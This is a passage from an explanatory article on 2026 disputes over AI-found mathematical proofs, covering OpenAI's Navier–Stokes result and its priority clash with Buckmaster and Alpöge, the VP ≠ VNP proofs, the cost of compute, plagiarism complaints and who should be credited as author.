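| 5 September | OpenAI's agents find a Navier–Stokes blow-up with a smooth force, after about 88 hours |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes verifying the proof in Lean and contacts the pair |
| 7 September | Late in the evening, the pair publish their Euler result |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its Navier–Stokes proof |
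| 20 November | The pair release a Navier–Stokes blow-up with no outside force |

Both sides agree that a rumour prompted OpenAI's search, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed this publicly. Buckmaster says Alpöge had also received tips that someone had told OpenAI about their progress. The rumour was wrong, because the pair had solved the Euler problem with a force, not a Millennium problem. OpenAI says it learned this only when it contacted them after finishing its own proof. Knowing that a rival has succeeded has always helped other researchers, but here a false report was enough to prompt a search that succeeded within days.

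OpenAI took about 105 hours to find and verify its proof. The pair had verified theirs 16 days before they published it, enough time to run a search of that length three times. They used the time to make the proof readable. Scientific American reports that the AI's English explanation was barely readable, and Tao writes that the pair had to release their work far earlier than planned. They kept their priority, since OpenAI recognises that they were first to solve the forced Euler problem, but they lost the chance to take the next step themselves before anyone knew what they were working towards.

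#### What happened to the drafts

Buckmaster says the two mathematicians had been giving all their drafts to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. When he asked OpenAI whether its model could have learned from the drafts, the company said that the model did not look up user data. He says he asked again, this time about training, and got no answer. OpenAI later wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication. It said it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, but it considers this unlikely.

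The similarity between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the pair's work is weak evidence of a leak. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* quotes the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck as saying that the company's agents solved the Euler problem by totally different means, but reports that their Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method to the pair's. Buckmaster found this suspicious because hardly anyone else was trying to add a force. However, two of the four official versions of the prize problem include a force, and OpenAI says it gave separate groups of agents all four versions. It also says the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been developing their approach for years.

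In *The Navier-Stokes Week AI*, Buckmaster (2026) questioned OpenAI's statement that training had begun on 28 August. The date matters because the pair had already written and verified their Euler proof by then. TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* lists information that could answer the question: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and the logs of its agents.

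Scientists have long had to show unpublished work to potential rivals, for example when a competitor referees their paper. But a referee normally sees only the finished paper, while an AI provider may hold months of drafts and failed attempts and may also have a model that can continue the work. Even if OpenAI did nothing wrong, a mathematician racing an AI company now has good reason not to use that company's tools.

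#### The offer of a joint release

OpenAI says it offered to publish at the same time as the pair and to recognise their priority. In his first message to Alpöge, quoted by TNW, Bubeck promised the two mathematicians "all the academic accolades" for the result. Buckmaster describes two proposals, both of which he declined. In one, the pair would publish their Euler result and OpenAI would publish Navier–Stokes the next day. In the other, he alone would write the paper on Navier–Stokes and acknowledge that an OpenAI model had solved it.

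The sharpest disagreement is about Alpöge. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked to have Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck denies ever trying to remove Alpöge from the pair's own work, and says the discussion was about a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, which an Anthropic employee could not appropriately sign. Bubeck also says the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models, while Buckmaster describes their collaboration as purely personal.

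Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* takes its title from a remark that Buckmaster says OpenAI made in a meeting on 6 September, after he had threatened to make the dispute public. Bubeck has apologised for the wording and says it was not meant as a threat. No outsider has checked either account of the calls.

Bubeck also said in his message that the model had needed "very little human input". According to OpenAI's account, people chose the versions of the problem, moved agents to Navier–Stokes after the Euler attempt succeeded, and used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. Bubeck says nobody on the team knew enough fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics. Both accounts could be true, in which case the people at OpenAI deserve credit for managing the search but little for the argument.

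#### The November proof

Buckmaster and Alpöge's November result is stronger than OpenAI's because it needs no outside force. A force of zero counts as smooth, so the result also settles the version of the problem that OpenAI solved. Tao (2026) explains the strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Buckmaster and Alpöge computed an approximate solution that repeats its shape on ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

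With Matei Coiculescu, they also released a readable proof that the Euler equations can blow up without a force. OpenAI had reported in September that its agents had settled that question. Tao ranks the November results by how well mathematicians have digested them, and puts the readable Euler proof first. The Navier–Stokes paper still needs a proper rewrite. He puts last a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with an internal AI model and that exists only as an enormous Lean file. Tao notes that when a proof has a human author, mathematicians can at least ask that person about it.

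### Two companies on the same evening

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. This conjecture is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the still unproven claim that some problems are hard to solve even though a computer can check their answers quickly.

The conjecture concerns two nearly identical formulas. For a square of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A computer can find the determinant of a 30-by-30 square in tens of thousands of steps, but the best general methods for the permanent take billions. The proofs show that no method built from additions and multiplications can avoid this difference, because the work needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the square's size.

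Anthropic published its proof that VP ≠ VNP 3 hours and 47 minutes before OpenAI published its own, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes the proofs as independent. 张's *两大AI公司同日公布"VP≠VNP"问题证明* (2026) adds that they share some ideas but differ in key steps. The two proofs therefore confirm each other more strongly than Ragavan's and Ananth's near-identical proofs do, since those came from the same model.

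OpenAI's release included 440,000 lines of Lean. Translating its Navier–Stokes proof into Lean had taken 17 hours, so OpenAI probably had most of this proof before it could read Anthropic's. It may still have chosen to publish that evening because Anthropic just had. Neither company's release time shows when it made the discovery. A priority rule that credits Anthropic would reward it for deciding to publish sooner, even though it may have found its proof later.

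### Who can afford to compete

Ragavan, Ananth and Sahai used a model that anyone could pay to use. Solving Navier–Stokes cost far more. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens (chunks of text) the agents produced across all the problems would have cost $15 million at public prices for GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes search used about 130 billion of those tokens, which would have cost about $6.5 million.

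Even well-funded researchers could not have bought access to the model, because it was not for sale. Access had already been a problem in First Proof, a test in which mathematicians set ten small problems from their own unpublished papers. Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that OpenAI and Google between them solved as many as eight. Public models solved two, and outsiders who linked several models together solved one more. The companies may have had better models, better ways of combining them, or undisclosed human help. Public models have improved greatly since March, but so have the companies' private ones.

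A private model can be cheap to run. OpenAI put the token cost of its ten August results at $2,000. When a problem takes thousands of agents, as Navier–Stokes did, only groups with enough computing power can compete. For many other problems, early access to the model matters more, and that advantage ends when the company releases the model.

In Gizmodo's *The Fight Over OpenAI's Math Breakthrough*, Tao warns that even a rumour can now provoke a huge AI effort that overwhelms the original project, and that mathematicians may respond by no longer sharing promising directions. Firms already delay papers for competitive reasons. If academics did the same, there would be fewer talks like the one at the Simons Institute, without which the encryption problem might have stayed unsolved for longer.

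### Uncredited ideas

Some mathematicians complained about credit even when nobody was racing them. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes the reaction to the ten results OpenAI announced in August. One result improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of 1,000 or more dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said its central argument came from a 2016 paper by Miller and a collaborator, and that OpenAI had presented the argument as its own. Miller called this effectively plagiarism.

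Mathematicians had wondered whether all groups share a certain property, and another result showed that at least one does not. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge found that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had said in its announcement that nobody had made progress on the main result of each problem for at least a decade. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper, and he blamed the company's publicity.

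OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. It corrected the announcement and promised small updates to the paper. The reply is a reasonable defense of errors in general, since people also miss earlier work. But Miller and Fournier-Facio had not complained about correctness, and a company that publishes ten results at once leaves much of the checking to others.

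Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that the problem is built into language models, which usually can't trace a passage back to the documents it came from. When a user asks whether an idea is new, the model may report finding nothing similar, and the user then claims the idea in good faith. Mossel wants anyone who attributes a discovery to AI to publish the training code, the training data, the model itself and the full record of prompts and answers. That record is the easiest to provide. The training data would be the most useful for finding uncredited sources, but commercial developers rarely release it. Mossel names IBM's Granite models as an exception.

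### Early-career mathematicians

Credit matters most to people who don't yet have permanent jobs. Hill and Stein found that, even before AI could write proofs, being scooped did more lasting harm to newcomers than to veterans. Broadbent worries that AI can now do the kind of work supervisors normally give graduate students, and Ananth is glad to be past that stage.

Ragavan, a third-year doctoral student, is uneasy too but has adapted, telling Scientific American that research now looks nothing like it did two months earlier. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, is more hopeful. He told Howlett in March that AI tools should make it possible to do the best work of a career within five years. But students looking for a first university post have more to fear than Litt, who already has one.

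The views of these few people can't show how many young mathematicians will leave the field. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician on the First Proof team, told Howlett that one of the team's main aims is to let young people know what mathematics will look like in a few years.

### Who should be the author?

Mathematicians and AI companies disagree about who should be listed as author of a proof that AI found. The Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI publishes papers under the company's name. Anthropic lists Claude as the author, and its 70-page paper on VP ≠ VNP names no human.

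Another approach would be to give credit for understanding. Litt told Howlett that a mathematician's job would not change even if AI had already written down every possible proof, because "the job now is to try to understand things". On this view, a correct proof achieves little until people learn something from it. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026), mathematicians said two weeks after OpenAI's announcement that they had not learned much from the Navier–Stokes proof. People can learn more from a proof as they study it. Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher quoted by 张, called the VP ≠ VNP work a powerful tool for studying why some computations are hard.

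The encryption papers are a good test of these positions, because the researchers recorded what they did and both sides accept the facts.

Under human-only credit, Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai would remain the authors. The main advantage is that they can answer for mistakes, and they state in the paper that they are fully accountable for it. But a reader who saw only their names would assume they had thought of the proof. The rule works here because the paper also includes a table of AI use. Even that table is incomplete, because it omits the speaker at the Simons Institute who had posed the question to both sides.

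Under company authorship, OpenAI would join or even replace the researchers as an author of both original papers. That would be hard to justify, because although OpenAI built the model, nothing suggests that its staff chose this problem or checked the proofs. Company authorship makes more sense for Navier–Stokes, where OpenAI employees organised the search and could answer questions about it. But this approach can also make authorship depend on commercial rivalry, which was Bubeck's stated reason for not wanting an Anthropic employee to sign OpenAI's proof.

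If GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra were listed as the author, the two papers would be one discovery made twice by the same author. Crediting the model comes closest to describing where the ideas came from, and naming the exact version would help explain why the Lyon team, with older models, made less progress. But a model can't defend a proof, correct it years later or be harmed by losing a race. Listing it as the sole author would also hide Ragavan's decision to push for a simpler method. A statement of AI use can name the model just as precisely without making it an author.

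Publishing the prompts, as Mossel proposes, would let others judge how much that decision mattered. It could also show whether the model found Broadbent's scheme in the literature or rediscovered it. If the model recalled the scheme from its training, others would need the training data to tell.

If credit rewarded understanding, it would go to whoever explained the result best, and the gap of 3 hours and 18 minutes would not matter. The combined paper would deserve much of the credit, because it gives two proofs of the step on which the originals differed and explains why earlier techniques fell short. Broadbent's group would also get credit for the original scheme and the extension to longer messages. But hiring committees can count publications more easily than they can measure understanding. And this standard would not necessarily favour people over AI, since AI drafted much of the explanation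 too, before the authors checked and rewrote it.
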